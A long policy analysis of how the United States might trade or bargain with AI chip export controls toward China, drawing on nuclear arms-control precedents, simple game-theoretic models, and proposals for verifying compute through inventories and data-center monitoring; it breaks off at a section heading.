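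The United States extended its controls after TaihuLight. In April 2021 it added seven Chinese organizations to the restricted list, according to the Federal Register (2021). They included the center in Wuxi that runs TaihuLight, the Shanghai center that designed its processor, and the chip designer Phytium. The United States still had leverage over Phytium because the company relied on TSMC to manufacture its chips. That year a Chinese team won a leading supercomputing prize for work on a new Sunway machine that China had not entered in the TOP500 ranking. The ranking had been a convenient way to follow China's progress but has become much less informative.

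### What replaced denial

| Case | What the target could make | What replaced denial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most countries with centrifuges | Basic centrifuges, usually within one to three years | Nothing specific; treaty promises and ties with other countries remained | Most never built a bomb |
| India | Reactors, plutonium and weapons, but too little uranium | Accommodation: trade in return for partial safeguards | More civilian sites under inspection; no limit on the arsenal |
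| Argentina and Brazil | Enriched uranium | Mutual inspection, later joined by the IAEA | Neither built a bomb |
| Chinese supercomputers | Processors and accelerators | Continued pressure, with more organizations on the restricted list | China kept building, and disclosed less |

These cases are a biased sample, because in each one the target learned to build what suppliers had withheld. Where denial worked, there may be no program to study. The cases therefore provide little evidence about how often controls fail, and more about what governments do afterwards. The categories also overlap. North Korea's 1994 agreement and the Iran nuclear deal, for example, both combined pressure with rewards. US-Russian arms limits may be a closer model for two powerful rivals than ABACC, since neither the United States nor Russia depended on the other for its weapons.

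Training compute also grows much faster than anything in the nuclear cases, so delaying a rival is more valuable to the supplier. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a rival two years behind trains with a sixteenth of the leader's compute. A two-year delay to a first bomb matters less, because the bomb works just as well when it arrives. Supply controls may therefore accomplish more against AI than they did against centrifuges, even if the rival eventually makes its own chips.

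Fast growth also leaves less time to negotiate a replacement for supplier controls. The suppliers reached an accommodation with India 34 years after its first nuclear test, and Argentina and Brazil took 11 years to move from their first nuclear agreement to ABACC. Based on the estimates for Chinese chips, a supplier could lose much of its leverage over AI training within a few years. Reciprocal visits and shared accounting would have to start while the rival still wants foreign chips, before either side is sure it needs these measures.

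## What to trade while the leverage lasts

A supplier that expects to lose its leverage can use some of it now by front-loading. It gives the rival chips or other concessions while the rival still values them, in exchange for obligations that the rival will find hard to undo later.

In the invented bargaining example, the deal failed because the rival's outside option would rise to 50, and the supplier could accept no more than about 44. The supplier therefore needs obligations from the rival that lower its future option by about 6. But the chips the supplier gives in exchange also strengthen the rival. If they raise that option by 3, the obligations have to lower it by about 9. A supplier that trades chips for the wrong obligations can end up worse off than with no deal.

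So far Washington has received little for the leverage it has given up. The administration described the resumption of H20 sales to China as a bargaining chip, but Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* also saw it as an admission that Chinese pressure over raw materials and antitrust cases was working. When Washington later approved H200 sales, the Carnegie Endowment noted that Trump did not seem to have received anything from China in return.

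### Returns that last

The best test of an obligation is what the supplier would still have if the rival left the agreement.

| What the rival gives | How it could undo this | What the supplier keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge of future restraint | An announcement, or a quiet breach | Grounds for complaint |
| Resident inspectors | Expel them within a day | A warning, and what they have seen |
| Monitoring equipment in chip factories and data centers | Remove it, which takes work and interrupts operations | A warning, and the records so far |
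| Verified inventory of chips and factories | It cannot, but the count goes out of date | A reliable count on a known date |
| Factory capacity dismantled or left unbuilt | Build it, over several years | The time that takes |

An inventory of China's chips would be especially useful, because published estimates of the total differ about fourfold. One thorough count would settle that. But if outsiders could then estimate Chinese production only to within 400,000 chips a year, the uncertainty in the total would grow to 1.2 million chips after three years. The supplier should therefore negotiate for repeated counts, or access to the factories, along with the first inventory.

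Monitoring equipment can warn the supplier of a breakout but can't stop one, so its value depends on whether the supplier can still respond in time. Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. IFP describes the technology as immature and says barely 50 people worldwide are working on it. An agreement signed soon might have to rely on inspectors and simple power meters, with only the rival's pledge to accept better equipment later.

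Some of the supplier's concessions are also easier to reverse than others. The supplier can revoke an export licence in a day, but it can't take back chips that are already in the rival's data centers, so the rival will prefer delivered chips to permission to buy them.

### Who pays first

Chips delivered before a breach work just as well after it. Half a million H100-equivalents, running at 40% of peak speed, could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, or 170 times what Meituan used to train LongCat-2.0. If the rival instead concedes first, it could open its factories to inspectors and then see a new administration cancel the deliveries, and it couldn't take back what the inspectors had learned.

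Matched installments limit how much either side can lose at once. Suppose each delivery is worth 10 to the rival, and the matching obligation, such as opening another group of factories to inspectors, costs it 6. Once the chips have arrived, the rival can save 6 by not performing, but it then gives up a net gain of 4 on every later installment. If p is the chance that the exchange continues after each round, the rival does better by performing when

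4p / (1 − p) ≥ 6

so p has to be at least 60%. As the rival's own chips improve, foreign ones become less valuable to it. When a delivery is worth only 7, the net gain is 1 and p has to be about 86%. The supplier should therefore ask for the most expensive obligations early.

Fixing a final chip delivery in advance can undermine the whole series of deliveries. After that delivery, the rival has no further chips to lose, so the supplier expects it not to keep its side of the deal and withholds the chips. The previous delivery then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning applies. If the rival instead had to act first in the final round, the supplier would have no reason to deliver. The deal therefore has to include something the rival values that continues after the deliveries end.

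In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the chips until the rival has met its obligations. This protects the supplier, and it reassures the rival that the chips exist and that the supplier cannot keep them. But chips lose value in storage as better ones come out, and the third party has to be able to refuse both governments. Hong Kong, where many H200s are already in storage, would not qualify because it is under Beijing's authority. The supplier could instead deposit money, which holds its value better than chips and would go to the rival if Washington canceled a delivery after the rival had met its obligations.

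After delivery, chips with built-in verification could report their location or the kind of work they are doing. Without such features, licence conditions may have little effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H200 conditions as difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China. But the rival has to accept the features and leave them working. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, so Beijing might treat a chip with built-in verification as a threat.

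Renting out compute avoids part of the sequencing problem because the supplier keeps the hardware and can cut off access quickly. But the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, doubted that an American cloud company would know which accounts were Chinese. An agreement could address this by requiring named customers, but that would only work for those who rent openly.

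Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, estimates how much of its lead the United States might give up this way. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent compute through large US cloud companies, the United States would have five times as much compute in 2030 as Chinese firms can use, or three times as much if China's own chip production grows quickly. With strict controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales, it would have 17 times as much if Chinese production grows slowly and five times as much if it grows quickly.

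The concession therefore gives up a lot if China's chip industry struggles and much less if it succeeds. A supplier that expects the rival to become self-sufficient soon should be more willing to trade. The figures also overstate how much compute China would have after a breach, since the supplier could then cut off the rented part. Rhodium adds that Washington has to close the unregulated routes to American compute under either policy. Otherwise the rival has less reason to give something up for compute it can get elsewhere.

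### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed an agreement to trade energy for nuclear restraint in stages. North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that could produce plutonium, a partly finished plant for extracting it, and two larger reactors under construction, according to KEDO, the consortium that carried out the American side of the deal. The United States offered two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, and fuel oil to replace the lost energy until the first of them was ready.

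The deadlines below come from the agreement's text and the American negotiators' talking points, both in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* (1994). The outcomes come from the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

| Step | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its plutonium facilities under IAEA monitoring | Within a month | The freeze held until December 2002 |
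| KEDO supplies fuel oil | 150,000 tons in the first year, later 500,000 a year | KEDO stopped shipments in November 2002 |
| Both sides reduce barriers to trade | Within three months | Washington eased longstanding sanctions in June 2000 |
| The two sides store North Korea's spent fuel safely | As soon as possible | Workers packed it between 1996 and 2000, but it stayed in the country |
| KEDO builds two reactors | 2003 | KEDO poured the first concrete in August 2002 and ended the project in 2006 |
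| North Korea accounts to the IAEA for all its nuclear material | Before key nuclear parts arrive | Never fell due |
| North Korea dismantles its old facilities | When the new reactors are complete | Never fell due |

The negotiators matched the two sides' steps by how easily they could be reversed. Either side could stop the freeze or the oil within weeks, so neither risked much by continuing. The steps that were hard to reverse, finishing the reactors and dismantling the old facilities, came at the end. When the agreement collapsed, the United States had not delivered a reactor, but North Korea still had its old reactor and enough spent fuel for several weapons.

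The inspection clause would have caused further delay. The IAEA needed three to four years to check North Korea's past production, but North Korea did not have to cooperate fully until much of the construction was complete. Washington tried to persuade it to start sooner but failed. A chip agreement would have the same flaw if it delayed the inventory until the rival had received most of its chips.

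By one account, North Korean cheating caused the collapse. American intelligence found that North Korea was seeking centrifuge technology to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb, which the freeze at Yongbyon did not cover. In October 2002 Washington announced that North Korean officials had admitted to the program. KEDO suspended oil shipments a month later. North Korea then said it would restart its frozen facilities, expelled the inspectors on 31 December and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January.

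Others put more of the blame on Washington. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for" to break the agreement. The Arms Control Association contrasts breaking the agreement with confronting North Korea and demanding that it stop. The reactors were also far behind schedule, and the first was unlikely to run before 2008. North Korea complained about President Bush's "axis of evil" speech in January 2002 and about American policies that contemplated pre-emptive attack.

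Those complaints cannot explain why the cheating began. Joel Wit, who coordinated the agreement at the State Department until 2000, said American officials knew of the cheating from 1998, according to Wikipedia's *Agreed Framework*. Slow delivery might explain it better, although North Korea caused some of the delay by testing a long-range missile that year. North Korea may also have wanted a second route to a bomb all along. Both accounts can be partly true, because a rival that doubts it will receive what it was promised has reason to hedge, and officials who dislike the deal can use that hedging as grounds to end it.

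The American side of the bargain also rested on an executive agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* explains that Congress had a critical role in whether President Clinton could carry it out. Republicans won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing. Trump would face a similar difficulty with a compute agreement, since Democrats take over both houses in January 2027.

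Still, the freeze lasted eight years. Thomas Hubbard, a former US ambassador to South Korea, thought North Korea could otherwise have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003. That figure is speculative, but the two unfinished reactors were 10 and 40 times the size of the working one. North Korea restarted the small reactor within months of the deal's collapse but never finished the large ones, which had decayed during the freeze. The halt in construction proved harder to reverse than the shutdown or the inspections, which is a reason to ask a chip-making rival to leave some factories unbuilt.

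### Whether to save chip controls for a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that Washington should use the threat of throttling China to get a deal under which both countries slow AI development. They think China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, also wants to use controls as pressure, but in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* he argues against offering chips in exchange. He thinks China would take the technology and break its promises. He estimates that China is eight months behind in AI and will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. Tighter controls could widen the eight-month gap to 18 or 24 months, and China would then see even modest limits on American AI as a gain. Bessent likewise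 credits the American lead for China's willingness to talk, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

McGuire's plan does not explain why the United States would still want to limit itself once it was two years ahead, when it might prefer to keep racing. His comparison with nuclear arms control is also incomplete. The Soviet Union did sign a partial test ban in 1963, when it was well behind, but the first limits on the two countries' missile numbers came in 1972, after it had roughly caught up. And if China's chip industry keeps growing during the pressure campaign, the United States may be waiting for better terms while its leverage shrinks.

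Mallaby would ease controls in return for an AI safety pact. He told The Wire China that the controls are "an act of aggression" and have not kept China from building powerful AI. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group argues that tighter controls make technical talks on safety harder. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling, more efficient algorithms and erratic American policy weaken chips as a bargaining tool. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* accepts that controls have slowed China, but argues that they only postpone the inevitable.

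Some of these arguments imply more than they are meant to. If better algorithms can replace chips, a compute cap is also worth less, however it is enforced. If controls have already failed, China has little reason to make concessions for their removal. But Beijing does seem to want them eased. Singer (2026) recounts in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that China sent diplomats to the 2024 Geneva talks who pressed for the lifting of export controls, while the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks.

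The H200 episode suggests that Beijing wants some other concession more than finished chips, possibly chipmaking machines. Those machines would also do the most to speed up China's self-sufficiency. Offering to keep servicing the machines China already has would be safer than selling it new ones.

Singer says Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks (*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). That may protect a modest exchange of safety methods, but it prevents the United States from trading its controls for anything.

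The convincing objection to trading chips for promises is much weaker when the supplier gets a way to check those promises in return. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes training limits that governments would verify by tracking AI chips and checking how developers use them. A supplier that obtained a chip inventory now would have the starting point for such a system even if the first agreement failed.

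### Judging a front-loaded offer

Before accepting an offer, the supplier should be able to answer these questions:

- What would it still have if the rival left the day after the last delivery? A promise alone justifies almost no chips.
- After each installment, have the deliveries added more to the rival's breakout capacity than the obligations have removed? A favorable total at the end does not help if the rival can leave halfway.
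- Do the obligations cover chips the rival makes itself and compute it rents abroad, or only the chips the supplier sells?
- Does the rival want what is on offer? Orders and street prices are better evidence than official statements.
- Who could block the supplier's side of the deal? The rival will discount a delivery that depends on a yearly vote in Congress or on one company's willingness to sell.
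- What will the rival still be receiving after the last installment?

The Agreed Framework suggests some early signs that such a deal is failing. One side falls more than a full installment behind while the other keeps delivering. The rival meets its easy obligations on time but finds reasons to delay the hard ones, especially access to factories. Legislators attach new conditions to deliveries the supplier has already promised. Intelligence agencies find a chip factory or data center that the rival left out of its inventory, and the two governments have no agreed way to discuss it.

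The supplier should also watch for the point when the rival stops collecting chip deliveries. By then the remaining installments will win very few concessions, so the supplier needs to have obtained the inventory and the access to factories already.

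## Setting limits that bind both sides

A supplier state that can no longer gain anything by offering or withholding chips can still bargain by offering to limit its own AI program. It accepts a compute cap and promises to keep to it as long as the rival keeps to its own. If the rival cheats, the supplier lifts its cap and starts building more compute. The rival then loses the benefit of the supplier's restraint, even if it buys nothing from abroad. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because doing so serves its interests better than breaking it.

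This threat can outlast leverage over chip supply, since it works for as long as the rival would rather face a limited American AI program than an unlimited one. But it requires a greater sacrifice from the United States than export controls do, because Washington would have to limit what American companies do at home.

### When cheating pays

In an example with invented numbers, a state that cheats gains 4 a year until the other side responds. After that, it loses 2 a year compared with having complied, because both sides are racing. The discount factor is 0.8.

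If the other side answers after one year, cheating brings in 4. The later losses are worth

2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.8² + ... = 2 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 8

so complying pays. If the answer takes two years, the gain rises to 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2. The losses start a year later and are worth only 2 × 0.8² / (1 − 0.8) = 6.4. Cheating now pays, although the yearly punishment is just as harsh.

For a yearly gain g, a yearly loss l, a discount factor δ and a delay of n years, complying pays when

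δⁿ > g / (g + l)

Here 0.8ⁿ has to exceed two thirds, so the delay has to be shorter than about 1.8 years.

The delay includes the time needed to notice the breach, decide on a response and carry it out. How long the last step takes depends on what the agreement caps. Under a cap on training runs, the supplier already has the chips and can start a larger run within weeks. Under a cap on chip stocks, it first has to buy and install more, and under a production cap it may have to build factories. If noticing and deciding take nine months, a state that needs one more month to act responds after ten months, and one that needs fifteen more responds after two years. In the example, the rival would cheat only against the second state.

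Production caps limit a rival's future power the most, as Chadefaux's model suggests, but they are the hardest to enforce this way. A supplier could shorten the delay by keeping spare chips in sealed storage. But the rival would want the same right, and stored chips would speed up its own breakout.

Threatening to lift a cap is in one respect easier than threatening to cut off supply, because no ally has to agree. But a government that fears an AI race may not want to start one, even in response to cheating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race toward superintelligence or pause. Under some conditions, the leading state pauses even though the other is racing, because it fears a catastrophe and expects to stay ahead anyway. The trailing state races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. Such a leader would not carry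 out a threat to lift its cap, and its rival could work this out. For reciprocal caps to work, governments must therefore fear a race enough to want limits, but not so much that they would refuse to race if the limits failed.

### False alarms and graduated responses

Lifting the whole cap at the first sign of cheating would let the other side respond quickly, but the sign may be a false alarm. Suppose a rival cheats in 5% of years, and monitors catch 80% of real breaches and raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Over a century, they would raise on average 4 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about 70% of alarms would be false. If every alarm ended the agreement, two states that never cheated would have only about a 35% chance of keeping it for ten years.

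Waiting for confirmation would prevent most of these mistakes, but it could add the second year of delay that makes cheating worthwhile. A graduated response reduces this problem. In the two-year case, suppose the supplier responds partially after one year, halving the cheater's gain in the second. The cheater then gains 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.6, which is less than the 6.4 it loses later, so complying is again the better choice.

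The supplier might start by demanding an explanation and a site visit, then stop sharing its data, then raise its own cap by the amount of the suspected excess. It would lift the cap entirely only after confirming a serious breach. It should be able to reverse the early steps if the alarm proves false. It can resume sharing data, but a government is unlikely to delete a powerful model it has just trained.

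### When one breakout is enough

These calculations assume that the other side can still respond, but a breakout might give the cheater a lead that nobody can close. In the example, a permanent gain of 4 a year is worth 20. If the normal delay is one year, cheating is worthwhile once the chance of such a lead exceeds one in six, so a ruler could find the gamble attractive even when a permanent lead is unlikely.

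Experts disagree about how likely a permanent lead is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft agreement, warns that AI systems able to do AI research might produce substantially superhuman ones within months or a few years. A response that took a year could come too late. Roussel and colleagues leave open how large the winner's advantage would be, because the losing state may share in the benefits and turning a lead into military power takes time. In their model, a smaller advantage makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

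In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) likewise argue that agreements are more stable when the first state to defect gains little. They propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove how a chip has been used or enforce agreed rules on it. States would retaliate against any tampering they detected. In the invented example, reducing the cheater's gain from 4 to 3 a year makes complying the better choice even with a two-year delay, because the cheater would then gain 5.4 and still lose 6.4. Designers who cannot speed up the response can therefore try to reduce the gain from cheating.

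How much a state can gain by cheating depends partly on what the agreement lets it keep. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state would have to compromise many chips to get around rules on developing AI, but perhaps only one to extract a powerful model from the controlled system. If an agreement lets both sides build very capable models under supervision, a small breach could therefore be enough to steal one.

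### Strategic arms limits

The United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range nuclear forces although neither depended on the other for missiles. In the SALT I agreement of 1972, they froze their missile launchers at the number already built or under construction, which was about 2,350 for the Soviet Union and about 1,700 for the United States. The United States could accept the lower number because it was ahead in bombers and in missiles that carry several warheads. SALT I did not limit warheads, and both countries went on to add thousands.

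Congress asked that later treaties set U.S. limits no lower than Soviet limits. SALT II, signed in 1979, set an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. The United States never ratified it, but both sides broadly observed it until 1986. START, signed in 1991, cut each side to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules and added extensive inspections. New START, in force from 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

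The United States used a graduated response in the last years of New START. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The United States stopped sharing its own data and notifications but kept its warheads within the limit, and it offered to resume sharing if Russia returned to compliance. The State Department later judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024.

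The American response did not bring the inspectors back, but it left the main limits in place for three years after Russia suspended its participation. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

Reciprocity may be only part of the reason the limits held for those three years. Both countries could still watch each other's missile silos and submarine bases by satellite, and both were already spending heavily to replace old weapons. Each also had warheads in storage that it could load onto existing missiles, so it could answer a breach without building anything.

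Above all, neither country could gain much by cheating, because a few hundred extra warheads would not have let it destroy the other's submarines and escape retaliation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a companion to SALT I, also restricted missile defenses so that both countries would remain vulnerable. States with AI programs have no equally reliable protection against a rival that pulls ahead, so nuclear limits are an encouraging precedent only if a lead in AI turns out to be temporary.

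### Equal caps, fixed ratios and limits on growth

Washington and Moscow had forces of similar size when they agreed on equal ceilings, but the United States and China do not have similar amounts of compute. Suppose the United States holds 10 million H100-equivalents and China 2 million, and that each builds as much as the agreement allows.

| Rule | United States after five years | China after five years | Main objection |
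|---|---|---|---|
| Equal caps of 10 million | 10 million | Up to 10 million | Washington could lose its whole lead |
| Fixed ratio of 5 to 1, with the US capped at 10 million | 10 million | 2 million | Beijing stays behind for good |
| Each may grow by 20% a year | 24.9 million | 5 million | The gap grows from 8 to about 20 million |
| Each may add 1 million a year | 15 million | 7 million | The US lead shrinks to about 2 to 1 |

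Washington would probably reject equal caps on chip stocks now. Bessent expects the United States to have 80% of the world's computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that China benefits from slowing everyone down because it is behind. An equal cap on training runs might be easier to accept. It would stop the United States from training larger models than China but leave it with five times as many chips for running them.

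A fixed ratio has the opposite problem, because the side allotted less compute may reject it. Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse permanent second place, and Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. The naval powers did accept unequal battleship ratios in 1922, but Japan later abandoned them.

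The two governments would also have to agree on the starting ratio of American to Chinese compute. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts American compute at 9 to 12 times China's. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) cites Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who gives the United States 46% of global computing capacity and China 21%, a ratio of only 2.2 to 1. Wu may be counting ordinary servers as well as AI chips. A cap of 5 to 1 would force China to cut its compute relative to the United States by more than half if Wu's figures are right, but would let China roughly double it if AI Frontiers' figures are right.

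Washington already applies a ratio to one product. Its January 2026 rule lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States. AI Frontiers calculates that this could allow as many as 2 million sales. A ratio of 2 to 1 on new chips would steadily reduce an American lead of 9 to 1 if China bought its full allowance.

Equal yearly additions to each side's compute look like the most plausible compromise. The United States would keep its lead for years, and China could see that lead shrinking. Washington would have reason to accept only if it expected China to catch up at least as fast without a deal, so the offer becomes more attractive to Washington as Chinese chipmaking improves. But narrowing the gap is risky, because Roussel and colleagues find that states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level and a sprint could decide the winner. Each side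 therefore has to be able to detect and answer a breach faster as the two stocks get closer.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The same limits would apply in every member state, under a council led by the United States and China.

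The limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and LongCat-2.0 took about ten times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones of that size.

Nobody could hold more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. A single hidden cluster of that size therefore poses little threat to the ban, but a hundred of them, secretly linked, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days.

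MIRI's draft relies less on reciprocity than its equal limits suggest. Members would enforce the limits with sanctions and export controls, and would disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary. This is because the draft holds that superintelligence could kill everyone, and a government that believes this cannot sensibly respond to a breach by building it too.

Under the draft, inspectors can keep new chips from disappearing because they only have to track them from a small number of factories. Its export controls also work only while outsiders need the members' chips and machines. Its drafters warn that these bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer an agreement takes. The system could still work if China became self-sufficient, but the United States would need China's permission to inspect Chinese factories.

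MIRI's researchers concede that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it. Better algorithms could make models trained below the ceiling dangerous, so the draft also restricts some AI research. Inspectors would find a banned experiment much harder to detect than a large data center. NIPP rejects arms-control methods for AI altogether because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over inputs such as compute, factories and talent. This argument is stronger against counting AI systems than against counting chips, which are one of those inputs.

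### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes Plan A, which would allow much more AI development. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, make AI research public and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe without fearing that the other will race ahead.

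The summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports that, under Plan A, inspectors would track 98.5% of AI chips at audited sites. Developers would scale up quickly in the early 2030s and pause in the mid-2030s, once models matched human geniuses.

Plan A limits how operators use compute more than how much they have. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, describes the plan's caps on running models. Operators worldwide could use 100,000 H100-equivalents to serve consumers without keeping their data, 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic privacy guarantee, and 100 billion with no such guarantee. The last cap is more than 6,000 times the world's total compute in January 2026, so it would limit almost nothing for years.

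Plan A would enforce the deal with a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put its data centers in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. If either side detected a breach, it could stop the messages and destroy the other's data centers.

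According to 80,000 Hours (2026), in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal broke down, the compute built since it was made would be destroyed. In the repeated example, the response would come almost at once and the cheater would keep few of its gains.

This depends on controlling chip production, because factories have to build the mechanism that waits for the messages into the chips. The authors assume it would take about ten years for anyone to amass compute that inspectors cannot track. Other states in the chip supply chain would join after the first deal. Consumer hardware could also open a gap. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice current levels, governments might have to impose tradable caps or require chips that cannot train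 AI.

A self-sufficient rival could try to make chips without the mechanism in a secret factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing representatives of each bloc in every facility involved in production. Each chip could also contain one control processor from each bloc and lock itself if their outputs conflicted. Aarne and Petrie warn against letting one bloc supply the only processor for the other's chips, since the supplier could hide a flaw that disabled the chips unexpectedly. Both sides would have to agree to all this before their chip industries became fully separate.

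Friedman's main objection is that Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which would attract Beijing but probably make the deal unacceptable in Washington. *Is it Actually a Deal?* also doubts that China expects to fall so far behind that it needs such an intrusive agreement. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China does catch up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal. The reply is fair, but it means the two governments may want the deal at different times.

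Plan A also lacks a procedure for settling disputes short of destroying compute. At one point in the scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese training method, and the two presidents argue and threaten until they agree. The author who replied to the critique defended this as better than the present situation and invited suggestions for a better procedure. But if the only penalty is too destructive to use for minor breaches, a country could commit a series of them. The plan would be stronger if it included partial, reversible responses like those the United States used under New START.

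The threat is also dangerous when the evidence is unclear. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but to judge whether an AI project has become dangerous, governments may have to rely on experts who disagree. Friedman adds that exposed data centers could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm. The two countries may also not be equally vulnerable. China might gain from a breakdown that destroyed both sides' compute if its economy depended less on AI chips.

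Forethought is more concerned about what the deal would leave behind if it collapsed. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that more companies and countries would acquire the compute and software for a rapid breakout during the 2030s. A collapse could then set off a faster race than the one the deal had prevented. Destroying the newer compute would reduce this danger, but the published research would remain. Friedman reports that Plan A's authors themselves estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

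The scenario puts nearly all AI compute under supervision within about three years, but Friedman notes that its authors consider essential work on inspections and large-scale monitoring to be behind schedule or not yet started. Until that work is done, neither government can count on detecting a breach quickly enough for the threat of detection to deter it.

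## Checking compliance at data centers instead of through chip sales

To respond quickly to a breach, each government has to know roughly how many AI chips the other has, where they are and what they are being used for. Once the rival makes its own chips, foreign sales records give only a minimum count. Published estimates of China's compute already differ widely, and they will probably get worse as China buys fewer chips abroad.

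Replacing the sales records would take four steps.

| Step | What it establishes | Does it need the rival's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | How many chips the rival has on a known date | Yes |
| Monitoring chip factories and packaging plants | How many it adds | Not to see whether a plant is there; yes, to count what it makes |
| Observing data centers from outside | Where the large sites are and roughly how much power they use | Not for satellites and espionage; yes, for overflights and electricity records |
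| Inspecting data centers from inside | What the chips are doing | Yes |

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish unilateral checks, which need no consent, from cooperative checks, which do. They think unilateral checks can reveal a state's computing in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power, but not reliably what it computes.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide checking compliance into three problems. Inspectors have to keep monitored chips from breaking the rules, bring every new chip into a monitored facility, and find undeclared chips that already exist. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight sets of proposals and finds that they focus mostly on chips already under monitoring. That is a poor balance if a state can choose how to cheat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International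 Agreements on AI* that a state that wants to hide a violation will choose the check it is most likely to get past, so the weakest check roughly determines the strength of the whole system.

### The opening inventory

The simplest inventory needs no new technology. The rival declares its data centers, and inspectors visit them, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start this immediately if they gave inspectors access. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also rates physical inspection as ready for use, but warns that it takes a lot of labor and does not provide continuous monitoring.

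To detect undeclared chips, inspectors need an independent estimate of the rival's total to compare with their own count. They can get that estimate from foreign sales records only while most of the rival's chips are foreign. In the earlier example, a rival with a million foreign H100-equivalents and an uncertain number of its own had between 1.2 and 1.6 million in total. Inspectors who counted 1.2 million could not tell whether they had found every chip or missed up to 400,000. An inventory therefore gets harder to check with each year of domestic production.

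Between visits, chips could report their own location. A server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light,

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

so a reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometers of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But the method relies on a secret key inside each chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. The rival would also have to build the function into its own chips, and the supplier would have to trust the result. For those chips, cameras and repeated counts look more dependable.

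### Counting chips at the factory

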